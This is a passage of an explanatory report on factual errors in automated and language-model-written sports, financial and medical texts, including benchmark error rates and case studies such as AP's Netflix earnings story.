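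Readers can notice a mascot label or an impossible score without checking, but a jump shot described as a layup looks plausible. Finding the errors in one report from the Aberdeen experiment took 30 to 60 minutes with the game log at hand, longer than any ordinary reader would spend. Good prose may make readers even less likely to check. In *BADGE* (2024), a study of badminton reports, people gave GPT-4's reports an average of 8.2 and human-written ones 7.5, but they were rating qualities such as fluency and excitement, not counting errors.

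Automation can also turn one small mistake into 150 across the country, as On the Media's presenter pointed out. Allred's team could delete the phrases that people had mocked, but a language model has no database of phrases to edit. By November 2026, a new network called Beatline Sports was publishing daily posts and podcast episodes for every team in eight professional leagues, according to Defector's *There's A New Disruptor Throwing Terrible AI Slop At Sports Fans* (2026). Checking that many texts by hand would take a large staff.

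Published errors can also persist after they are corrected. Front Office Sports found that Google still listed one of the automated match reports Major League Soccer posted in 2025 after the page had disappeared from the league's site. Writers may copy a wrong score or a false "third straight victory" from such a page, and language models may learn it in training.

Errors in game reports could lose some readers money. RotoWire's audience uses its reports to choose players for fantasy teams, and bettors look at recent form. A report that credits a player's baskets to a better-known teammate could mislead both groups, even though bookmakers and fantasy leagues would normally settle results from official statistics. This risk is plausible, but none of the incidents above involved a known financial loss.

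The more immediate harm is lost trust. Gannett and ESPN both faced public ridicule that a count of factual errors would not have predicted. Gannett's stories got most of their scores right, as far as anyone reported, and ESPN's report may have contained no false statements.

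## Finance: from automated earnings stories to language models, 2014 to 2026

Publicly traded American companies announce their results every quarter, and nearly all the announcements contain the same few figures, such as revenue and profit per share. News stories about these results also follow a pattern, so they were automated early. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, switched to a template system for most of its earnings stories in 2014. Language models can now write much longer documents from company filings.

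### Earnings stories at the Associated Press

Before July 2014, AP journalists wrote about 300 earnings stories a quarter. Colford announced in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories* that the agency would publish up to 4,400 a quarter with software from Automated Insights. Zacks Investment Research supplied the data, and the software used it to fill in sentence templates that AP had helped design. AP planned stories of 150 to 300 words, and some reached customers within a minute of the figures' release, according to Nieman Reports.

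Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) reprints AP's automated story on Apple's results of January 2015. The program chose its wording by comparing earnings with the analysts' average forecast. Apple earned $3.06 per share and the forecast was $2.60, so the program wrote that the results "surpassed Wall Street expectations". AP had also defined phrases in advance for earnings below the forecast, such as "falls short".

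AP checked every story at first and planned to move to spot checks. White's *Automated earnings stories multiply* quotes an AP editor who said in early 2015 that mistakes had become rare and that almost all of them came from numbers entered wrongly at the start. Lou Ferrara, the AP manager in charge, told Columbia Journalism Review that the error rate had fallen from about 7% to about 1%, mostly because the program didn't make typing errors or transpose digits.

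These figures come from AP, which had invested in Automated Insights and did not publish its method. The lower rate doesn't mean fewer errors in total. If it refers to the share of stories with a mistake, the number of such stories rose from 21 a quarter (7% of 300) to 30 (1% of 3,000). A web search by Columbia Journalism Review found thousands of corrected stories, far more than 1% of the roughly 20,000 that AP had published by then, though many sites republish the same AP story. Most corrections concerned minor details, such as where a company has its head office.

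### The Netflix share split

On 15 July 2015, Netflix reported better results than analysts had expected, and its shares rose sharply after the market closed. AP's automated story had the headline "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts". The Los Angeles Times and CNBC were among those that republished it, according to Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*

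Netflix had just split its stock, giving shareholders seven shares for each one they held. Each new share was worth a seventh of an old one, so per-share figures from before and after the split are comparable only after adjusting for it. The table shows the story's figures with and without that adjustment.

| Figure | In the AP story | Adjusted for the split |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per share | 6 cents | 6 cents |
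| Analysts' forecast | 32 cents | About 4.6 cents |
| Share price since January | Down 71% | Up about 103% |

(Other outlets gave the adjusted forecast as 4 cents.)

The last row follows from arithmetic. A fall of 71% leaves 29% of the original price, but a shareholder now has seven shares for each original one, and 7 × 0.29 = 2.03, so the investment had doubled. Business Insider's *Humans* gives the price as around $700 on the Tuesday and about $98 on the Wednesday, when trading in the new shares began.

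Ferrara told Fusion that AP didn't yet know the cause. Talking Biz News later attributed the error to data that didn't reflect the split, while Columbia Journalism Review blamed the algorithm for failing to recognise it. In either case, the template seems to have worked as designed. Six is less than 32, so the program wrote that Netflix had missed the forecast. The story would have passed a test of fidelity to its input data even though it was wrong.

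Columbia Journalism Review recommends that such programs detect unusual values and alert an editor. A rule that held back any story in which a share had lost more than half its value would have stopped this one, but it would also have delayed some true stories about collapsing companies. According to Liedtke's *Correction*, AP's human-written story on the same results also contained an error. It dated the split to the previous week, although trading at the new price had begun only that day.

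### Six ways to misreport an income statement

The Netflix story combined figures from before and after a stock split, but a writer can also misreport a table in which every figure is correct. The example below is an invented company's income statement, in millions of dollars. Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, and operating margin is operating income divided by revenue.

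| Item | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,000 | 4,200 | Up 5% |
| Operating income | 400 | 504 | Up 26% |
| Operating margin | 10% | 12% | Up 2 percentage points |

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. A margin that rises from 10% to 12% has risen by 2 percentage points, or by 20% (2/10) relative to its starting value. Both descriptions are correct, and readers easily confuse them.

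| False sentence | Error | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Revenue rose to $4.2 million" | Scale | The table is in millions, so revenue was $4.2 billion |
| "Operating income fell 26%" | Sign | It rose |
| "This year's revenue was $4.0 billion" | Period | That was last year's |
| "The operating margin rose 2%" | Percent for percentage points | A 2% rise would take it from 10% to 10.2% |
| "Operating income rose 21%" | Wrong base | 104 is 21% of this year's 504, but growth is relative to last year's 400 |
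| "The operating margin rose 26%" | Wrong item | 26% is the growth in operating income |

*Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of question answering on company filings, has categories for several of these errors, including wrong units, wrong periods and correct inputs put into the wrong formula. A checker that only checks that each number appears somewhere in the table would accept the sentences with the wrong sign, period or item, as well as "rose 2%". It would also accept "Revenue rose 5% because of strong demand", where the number is right but the reason is invented.

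### Restoring a missing number

Many tests of language models on financial data ask questions about a table. Answers are easier to score than a report, because each question has one correct answer, but these tests don't measure which facts a model would choose or what it would add. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to writing. It takes sentences from the annual reports of large American companies and hides one number in each. The model receives the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences, and has to restore the number with its unit.

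Financial experts had picked 300 numbers that a reader could work out from the data given, and sorted them by the calculation needed. The table shows the percentage that four of the 16 models restored correctly.

| Model | One cell (212 numbers) | One item across periods (58) | Two items (22) | Several steps (8) | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
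| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2 | 93.1 | 81.8 | 37.5 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 37.5 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0 | 36.2 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 56.0 |

Even the best models made errors in some numbers they only had to copy. Accuracy generally fell as the calculations got longer, though the hardest group had only eight numbers.

One hidden number was the $20.2 million that a property fund paid for 90% of a venture, which then bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked the mortgage and answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the purchase price. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that the mortgage was about $40 million, leaving about $22 million for the owners to pay. The mortgage could be calculated from a table that listed an 18.1% stake in the centre with a matching $7.2 million share of the debt.

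On a larger set of 2,406 numbers from 453 companies, Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. The set favours these three models because the researchers kept a number only if all three had judged it answerable. Llama 3.3 restored 37.0%, and would have reached 57.7% without scale errors such as "$150" for "$150 million". A template system avoids such errors by printing the scale as part of its fixed wording.

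All the models in *FAITH* date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced the best of them.

### Correct digits attached to the wrong thing

Newer models copy digits almost perfectly and still give wrong answers. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, put 540 questions about company filings to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For each number i in an answer, a program checked two things. Vᵢ is 1 if the digits and arithmetic match the source, and Bᵢ is 1 if the number belongs to the company, item, period, unit and group that the answer gives. Over N numbers, the share that pass the first check and fail the second is

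(1/N) Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ)

The researchers call these "right number, wrong account" errors. The table gives them as a percentage of the numbers checked.

| Type of filing | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 1.8 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Executives' deferred pay | 1.0 | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| Investment managers' shareholdings | 18.2 | 17.3 | 34.3 |
| All | 6.2 | 5.3 | 14.9 |

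One question was how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, the holding of a single firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645. Other answers contained the kinds of error shown in the income-statement example. Claude Opus 5.5 made a scale error when it treated a figure of $542 as being in thousands and reported $0.54 million. DeepSeek made a period error, giving Microsoft's debt from a first-quarter report as the year-end figure.

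The 2017 basketball network that gave both teams a 38–26 record had the same fault. In shareholding reports, the data may not even include the unit. Managers reported values in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and in whole dollars afterwards, so a model has to use the rule that applied to each report.

The rates for shareholdings partly reflect the test's design. The models could read only passages found by a keyword search, and in a trial with standard queries that search found everything needed for only 57% of the questions. The questions on groups, which caused the most trouble, cover only nine groups. A financial analyst checked 360 of the numbers and found that the scoring program had accepted some wrong numbers and rejected some correct ones. After the sample was weighted to represent all the answers, 88.0% of numbers were attached to the right thing according to the analyst,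 against 90.6% according to the program, so the program probably missed some errors.

A report needs many correct numbers, which may be harder than answering one question. In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026), Gemini calculated the growth in companies' net assets correctly when that was the only question. When it had to fill in a table of several measures, it took figures from neighbouring columns, and for one company it gave a fall of 3.25% instead of 4.22%. *T2R-bench* (2025) tests models on writing whole reports from industrial tables. The errors it lists from 50 sampled outputs include wrong columns, figures from the wrong table and missing key facts.

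### Investment memos from company filings

The largest study to count errors in financial reports by recent language models covers 1,440 investment memos, which are short company analyses for potential shareholders. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four systems each write 360 memos, one for each of 30 large American companies in each of 12 quarters. Each memo was supposed to have 900 to 1,200 words and a table of main figures. The systems received official filings and earnings releases, sometimes with presentations or transcripts, so they drew on prose as well as tables.

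A program split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the same documents. It marked a claim as refuted only if the documents directly contradicted it.

| System | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with a refuted claim | Refuted claims in those memos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 1.57 |
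| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 1.54 |

Fewer than one claim in 50 was wrong by this measure, but about four memos in ten contained at least one wrong claim. Human reviewers agreed that 188 of 200 claims flagged as refuted were wrong.

Codex's errors cluster, as those in the 2024 weather forecasts did. Only 37% of its memos had at least one error, compared with the roughly 68% expected if errors were spread randomly across claims, and 25 memos had six or more. One reason is that Codex wrongly wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure, and it could repeat this error within a memo. In three sections of a memo on Home Depot, it wrote that the growth in comparable sales was "not disclosed", although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. The prompt told the systems to say when information was missing and not to guess. That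 instruction may have stopped them from inventing some information, but here it led to a false statement about the filing.

Most of the other refuted claims were wrong values, and 6% to 25% of each system's were wrong growth calculations. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos also found adjacent rows swapped in a table of forecasts, and operating cash flow confused with free cash flow, the cash left after spending on buildings and equipment.

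The number of refuted claims is a minimum count of the errors, because the program could not settle 5% to 11% of each system's claims and confirmed many others only in part. The Home Depot memo, for example, contains errors that the program did not refute. Its section on the latest quarter gives total sales of $39.7 billion, but sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. No department can sell more than the whole company, so these are evidently figures for the full year. The memo also reports that decor sales fell by 0.3%, but the next sentence states that none of the listed figures declined. The program marked the total as verified. It marked the three department figures and the claim that nothing declined as partially verified.

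The memos had 0.57 to 1.12 refuted claims each, or about 0.05 to 0.12 per 100 words at the required length. The best basketball reports from play-by-play logs had about 2.15 errors per 100 words, but older models wrote them, and a person marked every kind of error. The memos were also based on documents that already stated most of the totals and changes in words.

Code can do the calculations before a language model writes the text, as in the repairs to basketball systems. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a small experiment from autumn 2023 in which a program calculated each day's change in share price and trading volume and wrote it as a sentence, including the word "increase" or "decrease". The language model then only had to summarise these sentences along with news articles. The researchers found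 no invented numbers for the six companies they tested. This is encouraging, but six companies are too few to give an error rate. A program of this kind would still have reported a 71% fall for Netflix if nobody had adjusted the prices.

### Trading after automated stories

Errors in finance may matter more than errors in sport because people trade on the numbers. AP's automation let researchers test whether anyone trades on automated stories, because thousands of companies began to get coverage at different times for reasons unrelated to their results. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu compared trading in companies that had begun to receive the stories with trading in those that had not.

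*I, Robot Journalist*, from the Foster School of Business, summarises a study of 2,268 companies with a median market value of $250 million. After the automated earnings stories began, trading volume around earnings announcements was 11% higher on average than it would otherwise have been. An earlier version of the study put the increase at 38% (Nieman Lab, 2016), so the estimate depends heavily on the method. AP cooperated with the researchers.

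The extra trading probably came from private investors. The study found no effect on how quickly share prices adjusted to the results, and deHaan said that large investors have the figures within seconds, well before the stories appear. Their sources are also automated. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Thomson Reuters and Bloomberg put figures from press releases into templates and send them to clients as alerts. An error in one of these alerts could affect prices before anyone had read the original release.

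A false AP story would therefore mislead mainly private investors, who might buy or sell at a price that already reflected the true results. The study measured responses to automated stories in general and doesn't show how people respond to false ones. In the Netflix case, the shares rose despite AP's headline, and other outlets had the right figures. But a company worth $250 million may have no other coverage to contradict a false story. Before automation, AP had never covered 57% of the companies in the study, according to Nieman Lab.

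### Checking before publication

The main argument against treating these errors as critical is that professionals can check a memo against the filings. Publishers have good reason to require this check, since only a person or company can be liable for an error. Luo and colleagues describe a set of sample programs from Anthropic for financial firms, one of which drafts notes from earnings calls and filings. Its documentation requires a person to approve every draft.

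A reviewer who checks only some of a memo's 50 or so claims can miss an error, because nothing in the memo shows which claims are wrong. If one of 50 is false and the reviewer checks ten at random, the chance of finding it is one in five. Checking all 50 could take more time than the system saved. Reviewers can improve their odds by starting with the figures that matter most to a decision, or by looking for impossible combinations like Home Depot's department sales.

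In September 2026, Macabacus, which sells software for preparing financial documents, reported that 62% of respondents to its survey believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Many of them chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) also reports that 85% spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. The article's title goes further than the survey, which asked individuals what they believed and didn't establish what firms had sent. Macabacus surveyed its own customers and has an interest in selling them ways to check documents.

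*1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors* (O'Bannon, August 2026) reported a survey in which a quarter of executives said that AI errors in financial reporting had reached people outside their companies. The survey collected opinions and did not measure an error rate. Respondents can't count errors that nobody noticed, and an error in a client presentation may have come from a spreadsheet, a misread email or a model's text.

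## Medicine: from neonatal care reports to language models, 2009 to 2026

In a neonatal intensive care unit, monitors record a baby's heart rate, oxygen level and other signals once a second, and staff log drugs, equipment and treatment. A nurse starting a shift has to work out from all this how the baby has been. In the late 2000s, the BabyTalk project at the universities of Aberdeen and Edinburgh began writing programs that turn such data into short English reports using hand-written rules. The researchers tested whether the reports helped clinicians choose the right treatment, which few later studies of generated medical text have done.

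### How BabyTalk turned signals into sentences

The project's first system, BT-45, summarised about 45 minutes of data (Portet, Reiter and colleagues, 2009, *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data*). A later system, BT-Nurse, covered a twelve-hour shift. Hunter, Freer and colleagues describe a six-step pipeline in *BT-Nurse*.

| Step | What the program does | Example |
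|---|---|---|
| Translate | Converts hospital records into its own format | A typed note on a salt solution becomes a drug event |
| Fill gaps | Estimates missing entries | The time when staff inserted a breathing tube, from hourly ventilator readings |
| Analyse signals | Removes false readings and finds events and trends | A sudden fall in heart rate |
| Interpret | Judges how serious events are and links causes to effects | Too much acid in the blood because of poor breathing |
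| Plan | Picks a few key events and builds a paragraph around each | – |
| Write | Chooses words, combines facts and applies grammar | – |

The medical rules for the fourth step came from long sessions with a consultant neonatologist and a senior neonatal nurse. Strict fidelity to the data is an awkward standard in medicine, as the second step shows. If nobody entered a time for the breathing tube, the program's estimate of that time isn't in the data, but a nurse may still want it.

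### Decisions from text and from graphs

To test BT-45, the researchers showed staff data from former patients and asked them what they would do. van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, in *When a Graph is Poorer than 100 Words*, report the trial in detail. The 35 doctors and nurses each worked through 24 cases. They saw a third of them as line graphs like those on the ward, a third as text by human experts and a third as text by BT-45. For each case they chose from 18 possible actions. Their score was

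P = (share of appropriate actions chosen) − (share of inappropriate actions chosen)

If a case has four appropriate and ten inappropriate actions, a nurse who picks two appropriate actions and one inappropriate one scores 2/4 − 1/10 = 0.4.

| Form of the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text by human experts | 0.39 |
| Text by BT-45 | 0.34 |
| Graphs | 0.33 |

Staff made better decisions with the experts' text than with graphs, and did about as well with BT-45's text as with graphs. This was a respectable result for a prototype, since the staff used graphs every day. Portet and colleagues found that BT-45 described the timing of events less well than the experts did and didn't produce good narratives. These faults may explain why its text was less useful than the experts', but a count of false statements would have missed them.

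The trial took place away from the ward, so the staff couldn't examine the baby or ask a colleague. It shows that the form of the information can affect decisions, but not how much BT-45 would change real care.

### BT-Nurse on the ward

The researchers then tested BT-Nurse for two months in the neonatal unit of the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh, using live data. It produced 148 summaries about 31 babies. Nurses gave 165 ratings at the start or end of a shift, saying whether they agreed that the summary was accurate.

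| Nurses | Ratings | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a shift | 73 | 65.8% | 24.7% | 9.6% |
| Starting a shift | 92 | 73.9% | 23.9% | 2.2% |
| All | 165 | 70.3% | 24.2% | 5.5% |

The nurses who had just looked after the baby disagreed in seven cases, and those who had just arrived disagreed in two. The difference wasn't significant, so it may be chance. But it would make sense, because nurses who were there can recognise false statements that new arrivals would mostly miss.

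The researchers divided the nurses' written comments into 237 points, of which 109 concerned missing content and 46 incorrect content. Most of the incorrect content came from bugs, and some came from mistakes in the patient record. BT-Nurse sometimes listed problems that staff had already fixed, because it misread a database table. One nurse complained that the summary for a very small baby left out the size of the breathing tube, which the program never reported because the size is usually unimportant.

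The comments don't give an error rate, because commenting was optional and BT-Nurse covered only two of ten body systems. Hunter and colleagues wrote that the system had to become more accurate before anyone could use it routinely.

### Language models and structured patient data

Few published studies count the errors that language models make when they write from measurements, laboratory values or medication lists. The most detailed count is in *Automated generation of discharge summaries* (Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues, 2025). The study used Llama 3 to write parts of the letters that Heidelberg University Hospital sends to family doctors when patients go home. The model received structured data, including dates, diagnoses, drugs and abnormal laboratory results, on 25 patients who had had pancreatic surgery.

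The letters had 2.84 mistakes each on average, including errors of grammar and spelling.

| Mistake | How often |
|---|---|
| Wrong age | A third of the letters |
| Date of first diagnosis given as the date of the first visit | Half of the letters |
| Bowel movements wrongly called abnormal | 10 cases |
| False statements | 5, in 4 letters |
| Vague or misleading statements | 4, in 3 letters |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the last two rows as nine letters, but its own counts add up to nine statements in at most seven letters.)

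One false statement was that a patient had been slow to get out of bed after surgery, when the data showed the opposite. A misleading one described removing a drain as treatment for a lymph fluid leak, although removing it was a routine step in recovery.

Two of the most common mistakes, wrong dates for the first visit and wrong ages, had familiar causes. The data didn't include the date of the first visit, so the model used another date. It stopped doing so when the researchers supplied the right one. To give the patient's age, the model had to subtract the date of birth from the date of discharge. It could do this as a separate task but not reliably while writing a letter, and some ages were several years off. The researchers suggest calculating the age in code first, as others had done for half-time scores in basketball.

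The letters also left out a lot of information. None gave height and weight when the data included them. Fewer than half mentioned earlier illnesses, and about three-quarters left out smoking and drinking habits. Ganzinger and colleagues didn't grade the mistakes or omissions by possible harm. Five clinicians and medical students rated five of the letters against the data and gave them 3.88 out of 5 for factual correctness. That score sounds more reassuring than the count of nearly three mistakes per letter.

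Results are better for a narrower task. *A case study on using a large language model* tested GPT-4 on 14 days of readings from glucose monitors worn by people with type 1 diabetes. It calculated nine of ten standard measures correctly in all ten cases. Two clinicians then scored its written descriptions on five tasks. Average scores for each task ranged from 8 to 10 out of 10 for accuracy and from 9.5 to 10 for safety. The researchers didn't count false statements, and ten cases are too few to reveal rare ones. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, still call the evidence limited for systems that use reference documents to explain glucose data to patients.

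*Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested how well models could list a patient's medications from records in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. Every model had higher precision than recall with every layout of the data, so the models were more likely to leave a drug out than to add a false one. Because the output was a list, not prose, the test shows how well models read such records but not how they would describe them.

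### Summaries of clinical notes

Most medical research on language models starts from text that clinicians have already written, so the model has to shorten and combine statements but seldom has to interpret a table. The errors it makes still give some idea of what to expect when the input is structured data.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarise 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Physician reviewers found no errors in 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 misstated information in 10% of its summaries, added unsupported information in 42% and left out something clinically relevant in 47%.

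A single wrong word in a medical report can be serious. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* used reports on an operation that removes a blood clot from the brain after a stroke. Four of the models had hallucination rates between 23% and 25%. In 45% of these cases the model put the blood vessel on the wrong side, and in 31% it named the wrong vessel as reopened. The words "left" and "right" appear in nearly every such report, so a sentence with the wrong one reads normally.

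Including example texts in the prompt can lead to more errors. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* tested explanations that told cancer patients what a panel of specialists had advised. When the prompt included texts in the desired style, automatic scores for similarity and readability improved, but the number of explanations with a critical error rose from 5 to 10 out of 25. Ganzinger and colleagues found the same problem in Heidelberg, where Llama 3 copied whole sentences from the example letters whether or not they applied to the patient.

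Comparisons with doctors have given mixed results. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, raters gave doctors' notes 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and 4.50 for patient safety, and generated notes 4.52 and 4.06. But *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated records from family practices, found 11 mistakes in the generated summaries and 12 in those by clinicians. One generated summary correctly reported an increase in the dose of a diabetes drug but wrongly attributed it to worsening blood sugar. In fact the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the blood test hadn't been repeated yet.

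### Notes from recorded consultations

The largest manual count of errors covers software that records a consultation and drafts the note. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock family-practice consultations. For each note, two of the 50 participating doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

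| Type of error | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors | Errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement in the note | 12,999 | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) | 0.42 |
| Omission from the transcript | 49,590 | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) | 3.80 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that false statements are more dangerous than omissions because a larger share of them are major. This is true of individual errors, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major false statements, so a doctor who checks only for false statements would overlook most of the major errors.

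Of the false statements, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations, which reverse what someone said. The plan, the part of a note that lists next steps for colleagues and patients, contained 21% of the major false statements, more than any other section.

The 450 notes came from 18 versions of the software. One version extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, an approach that had helped basketball systems. But it made 25 major false statements in 25 notes, while a version that wrote the note directly made 4 in the same number. The best version made two major false statements and no major omissions in 25 notes. Most of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells such software, and the first prompts they tested came from its product.

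*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* covered 31 recorded calls between doctors about moving patients with severe heart attacks. Several times, a caller said that a drug was ready or under consideration, and the summary reported that the patient had received it. Two summaries put events in the wrong order. In another case, the patient had confusion and liver disease, and the model inferred a brain disorder caused by liver failure. The raters marked this reasonable guess as a hallucination because neither doctor had mentioned the diagnosis.

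Published error rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. The rates vary partly because they are measured in different units. The lowest is the percentage of sentences with errors in Asgari and colleagues' notes. If the same 191 errors were spread at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one.

### Which errors can change treatment

The argument for stricter limits on errors in medicine than in sport is that doctors act on the text. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for detecting errors in medical text, gives simple examples. If a blood glucose of 96 mg/dL becomes 196, a normal result looks like diabetes. If a blood pressure of 120/80 becomes 180/120, a healthy patient appears to need emergency treatment, and the reverse error would hide an emergency.

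Neither sentence would look odd, because a glucose level of 196 is a common finding, whereas a fan may notice an impossible score in a game report. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of artificial intelligence in clinical chemistry, adds that laboratory results depend on the method and the instrument. A model could therefore quote the right value and still interpret it wrongly by applying another laboratory's normal range.

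Omissions can be as harmful as false statements. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes discharge instructions for a patient whose doctor had changed six drugs. The changes included stopping atenolol, starting metoprolol in its place, and injecting one blood thinner until another took effect. One model's text mentioned no drugs. A model given more detailed instructions included the blood thinners and the metoprolol but didn't tell the patient to stop the atenolol. Every sentence in its text was true, but a patient who took atenolol and metoprolol together could be in danger because both slow the heart.

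Many errors would do little damage. Of the errors Asgari and colleagues found, more than half of the false statements and five in six of the omissions were minor. But *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports that 10 of 19 false statements were major in a Japanese hospital that used AI to draft summaries for rehabilitation patients. These grades are doctors' opinions on what an error could lead to if nobody noticed it, not records of harm. Such grading is rare. A review cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* found that only one of 30 studies of medical summaries had analysed the risk to patients.

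### What one error in a thousand reports would mean

Thomson and Reiter's limit for medical reports is 0.001 errors per report. A hospital that produces 500 reports a day could meet this limit and still make an error every two days, or about 180 a year. If nearly half of those errors were major, as with the false statements above, about 80 reports a year could lead to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

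The best version of Asgari and colleagues' software made 0.08 major false statements per note, 80 times the limit of 0.001. At 500 notes a day, that would be 40 a day. The rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only two errors in 25 notes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 per note, which is still ten times the limit, to 0.29.

Showing that a system meets the limit takes far larger samples. If a system makes λ errors per report on average and the errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n reports is

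e^(−λn)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%, so λn must be at least 3. When λ = 0.001, they need the 3,000 error-free reports mentioned earlier. If the sample contains one error, they need about 4,700 reports, and if it contains two, about 6,300.

The table applies the same formula to the samples described above. The last column gives the highest error rate that the testers couldn't have ruled out even if they had found no errors in a sample of that size.

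| Source | Sample | Errors per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ganzinger and colleagues | 25 letters | 120 |
| Calls about heart attack patients | 31 summaries | 97 |
| Williams and colleagues | 100 summaries per model | 30 |
| Hunter and colleagues | 148 summaries | 20 |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes | 7 |

None of these samples could have confirmed a rate of one per thousand. The formula also overstates how much evidence the 450 notes provide, because 18 versions of the software produced them from the same small set of consultations.

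Larger samples exist for simpler tasks. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,664 questions about patient records, with short answers that a program could grade. The program marked 78 answers (4.7%) wrong, and an oncologist then judged how much each one mattered. In 38 of 1,664 pairs of questions with the same meaning but different wording, the model got one right and the other wrong. Even this sample is only about half the size needed.

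### Whether review by doctors is enough

The usual reply is that nobody proposes to send these texts out unread. Ganzinger and colleagues, for example, wanted a draft that a doctor would revise while thinking over the patient's treatment. The doctor who treated the patient is especially well placed to check the draft, since much of it describes what he or she saw or did.

How well this works depends on how many errors the doctor catches. To get from 0.08 major false statements per note to 0.001, a doctor would have to catch almost 99% of them. The clinical studies above counted errors in drafts but did not measure what share a busy doctor would notice. The closest evidence is from basketball, where a single trained annotator found 82% to 87% of the errors on the final list. At that rate, 10 to 14 major errors would remain in every thousand notes, or five to seven a day in a hospital that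 writes 500.

Some kinds of error are harder to catch than others. In their first experiment, Thomson and Reiter recorded how often one of the three annotators missed an error that the other two marked.

| Type of error | Errors | One annotator missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 23% |
| Name | 105 | 20% |
| Word | 80 | 34% |
| Context | 19 | 47% |

The misleading mention of a drain in the Heidelberg letter and the false reason for the diabetes dose belong with the word and context errors, which people missed most often. Thomson and Reiter paid annotators to look for errors and assumed they would need about 25 minutes per report. A doctor who took that long over a letter would save no time by having a draft. Medical drafts have far fewer errors to find than the basketball reports, which had about 20 each. This makes checking easier but may make it harder to stay alert.

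Omissions are a separate difficulty, because the doctor has to remember a drug or go through the list again to notice that it is missing from a draft.

Another reply is that doctors' own notes are well known to contain errors. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. They say that the best versions of their software did better, but they counted only major errors in the generated notes and both major and minor errors in the human ones, which favours the software. The simulated family-practice records are a fairer test because the same raters checked both kinds of summary. In that test, the generated summaries were about as accurate as the human-written ones.

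If a system makes serious errors no more often than the doctors it helps, rejecting it for exceeding one error per thousand would leave patients no safer. But Reiter points out that in medical diagnosis, as with driverless cars, people don't accept from AI an error rate they tolerate in humans. Caution also makes practical sense because a fault in one system could affect patients in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's mistakes mostly affect only that doctor's patients.

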